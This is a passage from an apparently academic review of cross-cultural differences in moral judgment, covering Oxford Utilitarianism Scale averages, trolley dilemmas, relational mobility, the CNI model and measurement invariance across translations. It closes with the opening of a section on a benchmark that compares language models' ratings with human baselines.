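| English-language, online | 282 | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Latin America, 2020 | 15,420 | 3.88 | 3.38 |
| Germany, before the pandemic | 378 | 4.33 | 3.19 |
| Germany, after the main pandemic years | 348 | 4.09 | 3.31 |

Marraffini and colleagues take the closeness of the first two rows as strong evidence that these attitudes are not peculiar to one small community, though they add that the data can't represent humanity as a whole. The sample is described as covering "10 Latin American countries", but 14,443 of the 15,420 people were from Argentina. Only 214 were from Mexico, 37 from Honduras and 32 from Panama. Navajas and colleagues recruited them through the social media accounts of a series of public experiments and a popular-science project. So 3.88 is in effect an average for Argentines who follow science online, and it can't show whether Latin American countries differ from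 one another.

The samples' averages span 0.19 points on instrumental harm and 0.68 on impartial beneficence. That could mean that countries differ more over help than over harm, the reverse of what the pandemic study might suggest. But the German participants were about 25 on average, and Ambrasė and colleagues recruited them through a university's mailing lists and posters around Tübingen. They are not a cross-section of Germany, nor are the Argentines a cross-section of Latin America. Averages from different languages are also comparable only if the translated items measure the same attitudes in the same way.

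The smaller gaps between countries are about the size of differences within one place. The mostly Argentine sample scored 0.23 points higher on impartial beneficence than the English-language one. Two German samples from the same town, asked the same questions a few years apart, differed by 0.24 points. Across both German samples, women scored 0.28 points higher than men. A gap of a quarter of a point between two countries could therefore arise from the year of the survey or from who happened to respond.

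Almost all of the clear change in Germany came from one item, which says that failing to help someone is just as wrong as actively harming them. Average agreement with it fell from 4.65 to 3.83, while agreement with giving up a kidney or a leg for someone else barely changed. An average over five items can hide such a shift, and two countries could also reach the same score by agreeing with different statements.

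*Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, a 2025 paper named after the questionnaire, reports the broadest test of a Spanish version. It covers 3,427 people (1,047 in Spain, 1,039 in Chile and 1,341 in Colombia). The split between harm and help appeared in all three countries, and in each one women scored higher on impartial beneficence and men on instrumental harm. Older people in Spain and Chile favoured impartial help more and accepted harm less than younger people did, but the paper does not report this pattern for Colombia. Two thirds of the participants were women, which would tend to raise overall impartial beneficence scores.

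### Family and strangers

So far "stranger" has mostly meant a foreigner. But impartial beneficence also rules out favoring one's mother or child, and a supporter of generous foreign aid could find that absurd.

The OUS is a weak test of the point. Only one of its five items on impartial beneficence mentions people close to the respondent. It says that people should care equally about everyone on the planet and should not favour those who are physically or emotionally close. The other four concern giving up a kidney, sacrificing a leg, donating spare money and the wrongness of failing to help. Someone who thinks everyone has demanding duties to help others, but should help their own family first, could still get a high score. On the item about closeness, the two German samples averaged 4.27 and 4.22, just above the neutral point of 4. Answers varied widely, so many people clearly disagreed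 with it.

People often claim that East Asians are more partial to family than Westerners, and a recent comparison of China and the United States bears on this indirectly. In *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked 301 Chinese and 273 American adults to rate 24 acts of bad behaviour, such as eating more than a fair share of food bought together or failing to defend someone under unfair attack. Participants judged each act as done by a parent, a boss, a colleague or a salesperson.

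Overall, people were most lenient when a parent was at fault and harshest when a salesperson was. The Chinese participants judged bosses, colleagues and salespeople more severely than the Americans did, but parents less severely. The relationship therefore affected the Chinese participants' judgments more.

This evidence is about forgiving relatives, not helping them. A person can excuse a father's rudeness and still think that a stranger in danger has an equal claim to rescue. The samples were also poorly matched, since the Americans' average age was 44 and the Chinese participants' was 28. The paper also prints exactly the same margin of error for the overall gap between parents and salespeople, rated on a 100-point scale, as for a different comparison on a 7-point scale in an earlier experiment. At least one of those figures is probably a mistake, which suggests careless reporting.

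Ding and colleagues summarise earlier research that comes closer to the question of duty. People in those studies gave more moral credit for helping a stranger than for helping a close relative, but they could judge a failure to help family as gravely wrong. Most people seem to regard help for relatives as required and help for strangers as admirable, whereas impartial beneficence makes both a duty. Researchers could therefore find a preference for helping strangers if they asked which act is more praiseworthy, and a preference for helping family if they asked which omission is worse. Unless people in each country answer the same question, an apparent cultural difference could be a difference in wording.

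### Do people who endorse impartiality practise it?

*Impartial Beneficence Predicts Greater and More Uniform Concern for Others* (2025) examines whether people who agree with impartiality in the abstract still care mostly about their friends and relatives. It finds that people who endorse the principle show more concern for others, and that their concern varies less from one relationship to another.

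Participants who endorsed impartial help seem to have understood impartiality as treating everyone alike, which sometimes conflicts with doing the most good. Navajas and colleagues asked their Latin American participants about five pandemic dilemmas, including whether to give ventilators to patients under 30 before older ones. A utilitarian might well favour the young, who have more years of life to gain. But people high on impartial beneficence tended towards a combination of answers that put public health first and rejected priority for the young. They also tended to reject relaxing the rules on animal experiments to get a vaccine sooner. A survey of 1,300 Americans, representative in age, gender and ethnicity, found the same link, with a correlation of .39.

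Bai and colleagues tested behaviour by giving participants in their eight countries a dollar to divide between Teach for All, a global education network, and its equivalent in their own country, such as Teach for America. Some participants could also keep the money. People gave about 4% more of the dollar to the global organisation for every extra point on the six-point scale of willingness to share resources, but only 1% more for every extra point on the scale about harm to foreigners.

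In a later experiment, the team had 1,162 Americans read either cosmopolitan statements or statements that favoured their own country before deciding where to donate. Those who read the cosmopolitan statements were more generous to the world, at least immediately afterwards. The results of such surveys may therefore depend partly on what people have just read or heard.

The donation results also give a rough idea of how large the national differences are in practice. Spain and the United States, the two extremes on sharing resources, are 1.08 points apart. If the link between scores and donations were the same between countries as between individuals, the average Spaniard would give about four cents more of each dollar to the global charity than the average American.

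## Why do the answers differ between countries?

Most explanations of these national differences deal with sacrifice rather than help to strangers. In the best-known explanation, which is based on reputation, Awad and colleagues proposed that people reject sacrifice more often in countries with low relational mobility, where it is hard to leave old relationships and form new ones.

### Relational mobility

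The argument is that approving of sacrifice can damage a person's relationships. In experiments in Western countries, participants had less trust in someone who would kill one person to save several, and were less willing to choose them as a partner. Someone who loses a few friends over an unpopular opinion can look for others who share it, if new friends are easy to find. People who keep the same partners for life have more reason for caution because the loss is harder to repair. They may hide the opinion or come to find it "unthinkable".

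Awad and colleagues acknowledge that two of these steps could be wrong. When they wrote, researchers had shown the loss of trust only in Western societies, where relational mobility is high. And high mobility might increase the pressure rather than ease it, because people who can choose their partners freely also have to compete to be chosen.

As originally predicted, acceptance of the sacrifice was higher in countries with higher relational mobility. Across the 23 of the 42 countries that had relational mobility scores, the correlation was .67 in Switch, .56 in Loop and .64 in Footbridge. The associations held when the team controlled for individualism, gross domestic product and religiosity.

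But these correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 23 countries. For Switch, the margin of error runs from .36 to .85. Most of the pattern also comes from Asia, where the correlations were .95, .83 and .93, and the reported significance levels imply that only six Asian countries were included. The other countries cluster together at high mobility and high acceptance.

China, India and Vietnam are probably not among the six. The mobility scores appear to come from a 2018 survey of 39 countries. *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* (Claessens and Kyritsis, 2022) matched the same scores to a larger survey that covered all three, but none of them is on the list of matched countries. If they are missing, the correlation leaves out Vietnam, the Asian country with the highest acceptance, and China, the one with the lowest.

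Claessens and Kyritsis also give a reason to distrust correlations of this kind: neighbouring countries, and countries with related languages, tend to be alike in many ways, so they don't provide independent evidence. They tested whether relational mobility predicts cooperative attitudes, as theories of partner choice imply. After controlling for geography, language, farming history and environmental threats, they found little sign of a link. Mobility did predict giving to charity and trust in people of another religion, but not returning favours, general trust or condemnation of cheating. They did not study trolley cases, so the link between mobility and answers about sacrifice might hold up under the same controls, but the controls that Awad and colleagues used don't account for the similarities between related countries.

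Some evidence from China suggests that people who endorse sacrifice are trusted less there too. In *The Effect of Moral Judgment on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* (2025), 159 Chinese participants had ten tokens to invest in a partner. Each token invested tripled in value, and the partner could return as many or as few as they liked, so investing required trust. In an initial round, participants invested about six tokens on average. Those who then read that their partner approved of pushing the stranger in Footbridge invested 3.7, while those whose partner disapproved invested 6.9. In a second experiment with 346 people, trust fell more when the partner approved of pushing the stranger than when the partner approved of using a switch to drop the stranger.

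These experiments fill the first gap in the argument, at least for Footbridge. But if approving of a sacrifice reduces trust more when it involves force, reputation should matter most in Footbridge. The gap between China and the West is instead widest in Switch, and relational mobility predicts acceptance about equally well in both dilemmas. A defender of the argument could answer that the pressure against pushing is strong everywhere, so countries have less room to differ. The loss of trust may also depend on the dilemma. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) points out that earlier research had used only a limited set of dilemmas.

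### Collectivism and other cultural values

An older explanation is that people in collectivist cultures, which put the group's ties and goals before the individual's, are less willing to sacrifice anyone to save others. Bago and colleagues expected this because some research suggests that people in such cultures feel more empathy, but they found no evidence that acceptance of sacrifice was lower in more collectivist countries.

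The team had also predicted that collectivism would make people more sensitive to the combination of force and intention, since people in East Asia report stronger feelings of guilt and shame. The Bayes factors ranged from 0.7 to 2.2, too close to 1 to be informative either way. When the team added back the participants they had excluded, the speedboat stories gave moderate support to the prediction, but the trolley cases remained inconclusive.

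A related measure, vertical individualism, did predict acceptance. There was strong evidence that people who see themselves as independent and want to do better than others rated the sacrifices as more acceptable. But this pattern among individuals may not explain why countries differ. Competitive people could be more accepting of sacrifice within every country even if competitiveness had nothing to do with the differences between countries.

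The assumption that East Asians are more group-minded is doubtful. Kusakabe, Maeda and Yuki (2024) note that cross-cultural studies have not found East Asians to be more interdependent than North Americans. They favour the view that people in countries like Japan are more concerned about rejection, because exclusion does more harm where relational mobility is low and new relationships are scarce.

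Other cultural traits may affect how much people object to force. Couto, Pilati and Kakinohana (2025), in *Understanding How Moral Judgments Vary Across Cultures*, combined 57 samples from 23 countries. People generally preferred sacrifices that required no personal force, but this preference was weaker in cultures that scored high on any of three traits:

- Mastery, the value placed on ambition and on changing the world to suit one's goals;
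- Dynamic Externality, a belief in fate or a supreme being combined with a belief in effort;
- Tightness, meaning strict norms and little tolerance for people who break them.

The result for tightness is surprising, because one might expect strict norms to make violence more objectionable. One possible explanation is that people in tight cultures already object to flipping the switch, so their approval has less room to fall when the case involves a push. The effect of force would then be weaker even if they were no more accepting of force. Couto and colleagues' result concerns the difference in approval between two kinds of dilemma, so it can't explain why one country accepts more sacrifice overall than another.

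### Expected disapproval and responsibility

If reputation explains the differences, people's answers should depend on what they think others would say. Xinyu Jiang and Nigel Harvey examined this in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, a small comparison of English and Chinese adults. For each dilemma, participants first estimated how many people out of 100 would find it acceptable to act, then rated how likely they would be to act themselves. The people at risk faced death in some versions and a severe injury with no lasting consequences in others.

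Both groups rated their own likelihood of acting lower than the acceptance they expected from others. The gap was larger among the Chinese participants, who expected about as much acceptance as the English participants did but said they were less likely to act (d = 0.28). Whether the victims would die or recover made no detectable difference in either group. Jiang and Harvey suggest the Chinese participants gave more weight to the people who would disapprove.

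The evidence for this is thin. The difference between the two gaps only just reached statistical significance (p = .042) and accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in answers. The follow-up comparisons also treated each person's answers to the four cases as if they came from four different people, which makes a difference look more certain than it is. The study didn't measure how much participants cared about disapproval. If the Chinese participants were more reluctant to act for some other reason, the results would look the same.

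A Japanese experiment suggests that reluctance to be responsible for harm is one reason the answers differ. *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* (Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura, 2022) asked 119 female students three times whether they should pull the lever in Switch. The share who said yes was 52.9% with five seconds to answer, 43.7% with no time limit, and 37.0% after a short discussion in groups of three or four. Students who didn't want to be responsible for harming the one person were consistently more likely to say no. Agreement with statements about that person's dignity and rights predicted their answers much less well, and only after the discussion.

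Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that "deontological" may be the wrong label for many Japanese refusals. They connect this with earlier work in which Japanese participants expected less credit for pulling the lever than Americans did. But their experiment had no participants from other countries, so it can't show that avoiding responsibility is especially Japanese. It also had no comparison group that answered three times without the discussion. Between the first two answers, everyone filled in a questionnaire that mentioned regret and responsibility, which may have caused some of the change.

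The questionnaire's distinction between morality and self-protection is also debatable. One of its items on responsibility is the statement that the respondent cannot sacrifice a person because of a personal decision. Someone might agree because they fear blame, or because they believe nobody is entitled to make such a choice.

### Outcomes, norms and inaction

A person who refuses to sacrifice one person to save five may care little about the total number of deaths, care a great deal about the rule against killing, or prefer not to intervene whatever the situation. A single trolley answer doesn't distinguish these patterns. Researchers can separate them, even without knowing people's motives, by using the CNI model, which measures sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews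 67 studies that used the model.

The method uses four versions of each dilemma. In one set, the participant is the director of a hospital where a student has caught a contagious virus. A drug would stop the virus from spreading, but its side effects would kill her. In one version the virus is deadly to children and old people. In another it causes only severe stomach cramps, so giving her the drug would do more harm than good. In the remaining two versions, the student will die unless the director lets her out of quarantine to get treatment at home, which risks spreading the virus, so the norm of saving a life now requires action instead of forbidding it. People who follow outcomes will change their answer when the stakes change, people who follow norms will change it when the norm does, and people who simply prefer inaction will say no to all four.

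The model describes answers as if people followed the outcomes with probability C. Otherwise they follow the norm with probability N, and failing that they choose inaction with probability I. In a trolley case, where the outcomes favour acting and the norm forbids it, this gives:

Probability of refusing = (1 − C) × [N + (1 − N) × I]

Suppose that in one country C is 0.3, N is 0.5 and I is 0.2. The formula gives a refusal rate of 42%. In a second country, C is also 0.3, but N is 0.2 and I is 0.5. The rate is again 42%, so a trolley survey would give the same result in both countries, although people in the second care much less about the norm and are much more inclined to do nothing.

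Gawronski and Ng discuss two cross-cultural comparisons that used the model. Speckmann and colleagues tested 392 people in the United States and Japan. Quian and colleagues tested 411 people in China and Japan and compared them with Americans from an earlier study.

| Pattern | Speckmann and colleagues | Quian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to consequences (C) | Weaker in Japan than in the US | No reliable difference |
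| Sensitivity to norms (N) | No significant difference | Stronger in the US than in China or Japan |
| Preference for inaction (I) | Stronger in Japan than in the US | Stronger in Japan than in the US or China |

The only result common to both studies is that Japanese participants preferred inaction more strongly than Americans did. Neither study found that Japanese participants respected the norm against harm more than Americans did, although the usual "deontological" label implies that they do. The inaction result deserves some caution because the measure of this preference (I) is the least reliable of the three. When Americans took the test twice, a month apart, their I scores correlated at only .41, compared with .81 for sensitivity to consequences (C) and .84 for sensitivity to norms (N).

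Speckmann and colleagues expected the difference to come from an interdependent view of the self, in which relationships are central to who a person is. But the American participants scored higher than the Japanese on both interdependence and independence, and interdependence was not significantly related to C, N or I.

The Chinese results are harder to reconcile with the trolley surveys. Compared with Americans, the Chinese participants were less sensitive to norms, no more inclined towards inaction, and not reliably different in their sensitivity to consequences. The formula therefore predicts that they would accept sacrifice more often than Americans, but in the surveys Chinese respondents accept it much less. Part of the reason may be that the Chinese participants were university students and the Americans were paid online workers. People may also respond differently to dilemmas about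 hospitals and epidemics than to those about trolleys. A general preference for inaction is a plausible explanation for low acceptance in Japan but not, so far, in China.

The wording of the question also affects these patterns. People prefer inaction more strongly and are less sensitive to norms when asked what they would do than when asked what is acceptable. This could help explain why Jiang and Harvey found a cultural gap in people's own likelihood of acting but not in the acceptance they expected from others.

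### Answering in a foreign language

Some apparent differences between countries might come from the language of the survey. *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?* (Kirova, Tang and Conway, 2023) describes two possible reasons why people might accept sacrifice more readily in a foreign language. The language may dull their concern about causing harm, or it may increase their attention to the overall outcome.

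The effect of using a foreign language is small. Gawronski and Ng cite a meta-analysis that found it only in dilemmas with direct contact, such as Footbridge, and even there it fell below the usual threshold for a small effect. They also combined the CNI studies, which had tested Polish, German, English and Iranian bilinguals, and found no significant effect of language on C, N or I. Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023), in *Meanness trumps language*, found no effect among 52 students who had spoken both Catalan and Spanish since early in life, though neither language was really foreign to them.

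An effect below that threshold would change a Footbridge rate near 50% by less than about ten percentage points. Language could explain some of the 17-point gap between Vietnam and Germany on the Moral Machine, but probably not all of it, unless many Vietnamese respondents also misunderstood the text. Language can't explain the gap between Germany and China, because the site offered both German and Chinese.

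### Does it matter if reputation shaped the answer?

If people in some countries reject sacrifice mainly because they would lose friends by approving of it, their answers would be a poor guide to their moral convictions. A standard for a machine based on those answers would reflect people's concern about their reputations. On this argument, an answer given under reputational pressure deserves less weight than one that a person would also give in private.

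It is unlikely that people in these surveys simply hid their views to protect their reputations. Visitors to the Moral Machine answered on a website, where their friends and colleagues could not see their choices. If concern for reputation lowered acceptance even there, it must have done so earlier, by shaping what people believed or felt, and beliefs formed under pressure can still be sincere. Awad and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that social pressure can change people's attitudes as well as stop people from expressing them.

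Reputation also shapes moral views in countries where most people accept sacrificing some to save others. The first evidence that people lose others' trust by endorsing such sacrifices came from Western countries, where most people still approve of diverting the trolley. If relational mobility explains the national differences, then Germans approve more often partly because they lose less when others disapprove of them, and their view depends on social conditions as much as the Japanese view does. A developer who discounts refusals in Japan for this reason would have to discount approvals in Germany too. People also learn not to steal partly because thieves lose their friends, and this is no reason to doubt that stealing is wrong.

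Jiang and Harvey cite an earlier experiment in which participants conformed strongly to majorities that opposed sacrifice, but less to majorities that favoured it. If that holds generally, social pressure raises refusals more than approvals. To correct for this, researchers would need to know how people's answers change when the pressure is removed, which a correlation between countries can't show.

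The reason for a refusal matters more directly when a machine makes the decision. A student who won't pull the lever because she doesn't want to be responsible for a death may have no objection to a machine pulling it. But according to Jiang and Harvey, the Chinese participants in an earlier study most often explained their refusal by saying they had no right to intervene. Someone who believes this could well believe that a machine has no right to intervene either.

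## Can scores from different countries and languages be compared?

Average scores on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale (OUS) can be compared between countries only if the questionnaire measures the same attitudes in the same way in each, a property psychologists call measurement invariance. Without it, a gap like that between the German average on impartial beneficence (4.33) and the English-language one (3.65) could come from people's views or from the questionnaire itself. Oshiro, McAuliffe and colleagues (2024) tested 14 translations against the English original in *Structural Validity Evidence for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale Across 15 Languages*. None met the usual condition for comparing its averages with the English ones.

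### How one item can create a difference

Researchers can't observe a person's attitude to impartial help directly, so they infer it from answers to several statements. The standard model, which Luong (2024) explains in the tutorial *Measurement Invariance Testing Using Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Alignment Optimization*, treats each answer as a sum:

Item score = intercept + loading × underlying attitude + error

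If the average attitude is set to zero, the intercept is the expected answer from a person with an average attitude. The loading is how much the answer rises for each extra unit of the attitude. Error covers everything else, such as a slip or a misreading.

Suppose that people in two countries, A and B, have the same attitude on average. In country A, each of the five items on impartial beneficence has an intercept of 4 and a loading of 0.8, so the average score is 4.0. Country B is identical except for the item about kidneys. The English wording is that people "should feel obliged" to give one away. If the translator chose a word closer to "forced", people with the same attitude would agree less, and the intercept might fall to 2.5. The average score in country B would then be (4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 2.5) / 5 = 3.7.

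The two countries now differ by 0.3 points even though their people agree about everything. That is more than the 0.23-point difference between the mostly Argentine sample and the English-language one.

A changed loading distorts scores in another way. Suppose the kidney item in country B kept its intercept of 4 but had a loading of only 0.2. The averages would match, but someone one unit above the average attitude would answer 4.8 in country A and 4.2 in country B, and someone one unit below it would answer 3.2 in country A and 3.8 in country B. People in country B would look more moderate than they are.

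Researchers find such faults by comparing the items. If people in country B really were less impartial, their answers to all five items would be lower, each in proportion to its loading. If four items fit this pattern and one doesn't, that one is suspect. But this method can't detect a fault that affects every item equally. If people in one country avoid agreeing strongly with anything, all five intercepts fall, and the scores look as if the attitude were weaker.

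### What each level of invariance allows

Invariance comes in levels, and each level requires everything the previous one does. The table follows *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* (Fischer and Karl, 2019), except for the strict level, which comes from *Measurement Invariance* (Cheung, 2025).

| Level | What must match | What researchers can then compare |
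|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which attitude | Whether both groups have the same set of attitudes |
| Metric | The loadings | How the attitudes relate to each other and to traits such as age |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average scores |
| Strict | The size of the error | The spread of raw scores as well |

Claims about national averages therefore need scalar invariance, and claims about trends need at least metric invariance. For example, studies summarised by Ambrasė and colleagues found that acceptance of instrumental harm rises with age in China and falls with age in Spain and Chile. This may be a cultural difference, but if the items have different loadings in Chinese and Spanish, the two trends may not concern the same attitude.

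Fischer and Karl think it is reasonable to run these tests and conclude that two groups can't be compared. They complain that researchers too often compare the groups even after a test fails.

### Fourteen translations of the OUS

Oshiro and colleagues used data from the 45-country trolley study by Bago and colleagues, whose participants had also filled in the OUS. For most languages, one group of translators translated the nine items, and another group translated them back into English without seeing the original. The translators then settled any discrepancies and tested the translation on two non-academic readers. The Turkish version came from an earlier study.

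The team analysed only versions with about 400 or more usable responses. They excluded people for much the same reasons as Bago and colleagues, but did not exclude anyone for knowing the trolley problem. They therefore kept far more of the sample, with 18,008 people, of whom 6,325 had answered in English. The share kept ranged from 55% for the Chinese version to 88% for the German one.

| Highest level shared with the English version | Translations, with sample sizes after exclusions |
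|---|---|
| None | Chinese (883), German (2,605), Greek (399), Hungarian (777), Polish (1,024), Portuguese (589), Romanian (630), Serbian (424) |
| Configural | Russian (414) |
| Metric | French (1,096), Italian (401), Slovak (461), Spanish (869), Turkish (1,111) |
| Scalar or strict | None |

The team rejected a level only if the drop in the model's fit was noticeable as well as statistically significant, so the failures at the scalar level were not just large samples picking up trivial differences. The configural test was stricter because it relied on statistical significance alone. It compared how well the model fitted the real data with how well it fitted after each of 1,000 random reshuffles of people between the two languages. The reshuffles show how well the model would fit if language made no difference.

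A translation can fail the configural test without being bad. The two-attitude model fitted the Greek answers better than those in any other language, including English, yet the Greek version failed. The test checks whether two versions depart from the model in the same way, so a translation can fail partly because the English answers depart from the model in places where its own answers don't. Oshiro and colleagues found only three adjustments that would significantly improve the model for Greek, and they regard the Greek version's problems as minor. They found 21 for each of the Chinese, German and Polish versions, which suggests that the items fit together quite differently in those versions.

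Mistranslation is not an obvious cause. The team paid a bilingual expert to review each translation, and only the Hungarian and Spanish reviewers marked any items as problematic. They marked two and four items respectively, all for grammar. The Spanish version still reached the metric level, while the Chinese, German and Polish versions did not, even though their reviewers marked no items.

Another German translation isn't clearly better. Ambrasė and colleagues reported that their own translation measures the two attitudes well. But on a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect, both translations scored about .92. Theirs reached .96 only after they allowed for extra links between the items on giving a kidney and losing a leg, and between those on caring equally about everyone and donating spare money. They also didn't test it against the English version, so the gap between 4.33 and 3.65 still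 can't be interpreted.

### The Chinese scores on impartial beneficence

The largest discrepancy in the study is between the Chinese and English versions of the impartial beneficence items. Oshiro and colleagues put it at −5.04 points on the sum of the five items, which runs from 5 to 35. That is about one point on the usual average from 1 to 7.

The paper doesn't explain the minus sign, but it almost certainly means that the Chinese scores were lower. For six other languages, the paper also separately estimates how far people's attitudes differ from those of the English-language group. That allows two checks per language, and in all 12 a negative figure goes with a weaker attitude.

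The team describes the figure as the part of the difference in total scores that comes from the questionnaire rather than from attitudes. If so, Chinese speakers with the same attitudes as an English-speaking group that averaged 3.65 would average about 2.65.

This probably overstates the bias. To calculate the figure, the team let every intercept and loading differ between the two languages. The model they describe sets the average attitude to zero in both groups, so each item's intercept is its average answer. If Chinese participants really were less impartial, their lower answers would produce lower intercepts and be counted as bias. The 12 matching signs support this suspicion, because a pure measure of bias wouldn't be expected to follow real differences in attitude so closely. The study therefore can't show how much of the point comes from the participants and how much from the questionnaire.

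A general difference in attitude can't be the whole explanation. If Chinese speakers were simply less impartial, their answers to all five items should have shifted. The team also measured how far the expected answers to each item differ between people with the same attitude in two languages. By convention, 0.2 is a small discrepancy, 0.4 medium and 0.7 large. In Chinese, the figure was 0.98 for giving up a kidney and 0.87 for keeping money one doesn't need, but only 0.13 for caring equally about everyone.

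The pattern also differs from what accounts of Chinese ethics would suggest. The item against favouring people who are close caused the least trouble. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *People Who Identify with All of Humanity Make Less of a Moral Distinction*, describe a Confucian tradition in which moral concern weakens from the family outwards, which would lead a reader to expect that item to cause the most. Oshiro and colleagues decline to explain any of the patterns, since they had several theories for each and no data to choose between them.

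### Reliability

The OUS is also a rather noisy measure. Researchers often want a reliability of at least .8, which means that at least 80% of the variation in scores comes from the attitude being measured and the rest from error. No version in the study reached that on either subscale, and most estimates were between .5 and .7. In the lower part of that range, almost half the variation is error. Ambrasė and colleagues did somewhat better with their German version, at .76 for impartial beneficence and .72 for instrumental harm.

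One reason is that the subscales have only five and four items, so errors have little chance to cancel out. This noise is a serious problem when judging one person, but much less so when averaging a thousand people, because errors in opposite directions balance. A larger sample doesn't correct a shifted intercept, because people who read the same misleading item will all err in the same direction.

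Low reliability also makes correlations look weaker than they are:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

If both subscales have a reliability of .6, the correlation of .13 between harm and help in the mostly Argentine sample corresponds to a true correlation of about .22. This is also weak, so the argument for treating the two attitudes separately still holds.

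### Comparisons that still work

Most discrepancies in single items were small or medium. Oshiro and colleagues note that small ones may make no practical difference, and they advise researchers to look at the size of the problem in each version, and not only at whether that version passed.

Some comparisons don't require equal intercepts. Six translations had the same basic structure as the English version, which the team takes as a sign that both attitudes exist in similar form in many cultures. Carron, Blanc and colleagues (2023) independently found the same two attitudes when they gave their own French version to 552 people (*The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*).

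Alignment optimisation partly makes up for the missing scalar invariance. It estimates each group's average attitude without requiring every intercept to match. The software looks for the averages that leave the least total mismatch between the groups' loadings and intercepts, favouring a few large mismatches over many small ones. In the example of countries A and B, it would attribute the difference in scores to the kidney item and estimate that the attitudes are equal. The method requires configural invariance, so the team could apply it only to English and the six translations that had passed that test.

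The table gives the resulting estimates relative to the English-language group. A difference of 1 is one standard deviation, which is how far English-language participants typically score from their group's average.

| Version | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| French | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Italian | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| Russian | −1.6 | −0.5 |
| Slovak | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Spanish | +0.3 | −0.5 |
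| Turkish | +1.1 | −0.6 |

The figures for instrumental harm are more trustworthy than those for impartial beneficence. As a rule of thumb, alignment works if no more than a quarter of the items behave differently between groups. For instrumental harm, the method flagged 4 of the 28 combinations of item and language. For impartial beneficence, it flagged 9 of 35, which is just over the limit. Four of those nine were in Turkish, so the high Turkish estimate rests on the only one of the five items that worked as it should.

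The comparison between French and Slovak is much safer. Oshiro and colleagues report that the French, Slovak and Spanish versions are fully invariant with one another, so even their raw averages can be compared, although their results include one exception, the Spanish item on political oppression. The three groups hardly differed on impartial beneficence, but Slovak speakers accepted instrumental harm more than French speakers did, by about 0.9 standard deviations. Speakers of different languages can therefore differ greatly in attitude even when the versions work alike. The participants came through a network of research laboratories and don't represent the French or Slovak public.

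A shared language removes the problem of translation, but people from different countries can still read the items differently. The Spanish-language group in this study combined participants from Spain and seven Latin American countries. The 2025 study *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale* confirmed invariance between Spain, Chile and Colombia. Its abstract doesn't give the level of invariance, and only scalar invariance would justify ranking the three countries by their average scores.

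The OUS is not unusual in this respect. *Investigating the Applicability of Alignment*, a study of the alignment method, notes that international research seldom achieves scalar invariance by the traditional test. *Measurement Invariance of the Moral Vitalism Scale Across 28 Cultural Groups* found a similar pattern with a questionnaire about whether good and evil are real forces in the world. Exact tests gave only marginal support for equal loadings on some items, but a less strict method supported comparisons of average attitudes.

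### Do trolley choices avoid the problem?

Trolley surveys report choices rather than scores, so they avoid this problem as long as they only describe what people chose. In Switch, 82% of German visitors to the Moral Machine accepted the sacrifice, compared with 58% of Chinese visitors, and reporting this requires no model of a hidden attitude. Concluding that Germans are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several raises the problem again, because that is a claim about an attitude.

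A yes-or-no question has a difficulty, Fischer and Karl's term for the strength of attitude at which a person is as likely to say yes as no. The difficulty can change with how "should" is translated or how strongly people believe that the five will really die. Even if attitudes to sacrifice followed the same bell curve in Germany and China, the two percentages could arise if the question's difficulty were about 0.7 standard deviations higher in Chinese. For Footbridge, with 49% and 32%, a difference of about 0.4 would be enough.

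The OUS has several items for each attitude, so researchers can check them against one another, which they can't do with a trolley survey that asks one question per case. They could treat Switch, Loop and Footbridge as a three-item scale, but philosophers designed those cases to differ in the details that change people's answers.

Repeated studies with different materials are the better safeguard against translation errors. The Moral Machine, the 2012 survey of random samples and the British laboratory experiment with real money used different texts, so one bad translation can't explain why all three found lower acceptance of sacrifice in China than in Western countries. The size of this gap is less certain than its direction.

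The shared order of the three cases is more reliable, because it depends on comparisons within each country. If a translation makes people less willing to say yes, it lowers all three percentages but doesn't change their order, unless it affects one case much more than the others. The finding that people in every cluster of countries object to force is more reliable for the same reason. It is harder to tell whether they object more in one cluster than in another, because that requires the rating scale to work the same way in both.

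### Unmeasured differences are still possible

Countries may still disagree morally even if their scores can't be compared. Oshiro and colleagues think that average attitudes differ between their groups. A failed invariance test may itself be a sign of moral disagreement. Suppose that Chinese speakers see giving up a kidney and giving up spare money as separate kinds of duty, while English speakers see both as part of helping others. No single score for impartial beneficence could then describe both groups, even though they would think differently about what people owe to strangers.

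The failed tests support the narrower claim that raw OUS averages cannot show how far apart speakers of two such languages are. This undermines findings of similarity as much as findings of difference, because a shifted intercept that can create a 0.3-point gap between countries that agree can also hide one between countries that don't. The closeness of the Latin American and English-language averages, which Marraffini and colleagues took as evidence of widely shared attitudes, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

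## Is it defensible to judge AI models against one human baseline?

Comparing AI models with a single group of people can reveal models whose answers are far from the human average, but it is a poor way to decide which of two similar models is closer to "human values". The Greatest Good Benchmark, for example, compares 15 language models with one sample of ordinary people on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale (OUS). Replacing that sample's averages with published averages from other samples overturns some of the benchmark's conclusions but not others.

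### How the benchmark scores a model

Marraffini and colleagues presented the benchmark at a conference in November 2024. Newer systems have since replaced the models they tested, such as GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, so the scores are out of date, but researchers still use the method and the questions.

Each model rated the nine OUS statements on a seven-point scale. The original questionnaire labels only points 1, 4 and 7, and language models are sensitive to which options a prompt lists and in what order. The team therefore wrote six versions of the instructions, which list all seven options in words or numbers, some in reverse order. A model that tends to pick the first option would agree too much in some versions and too little in others, so averaging its ratings across versions should cancel much of the bias.

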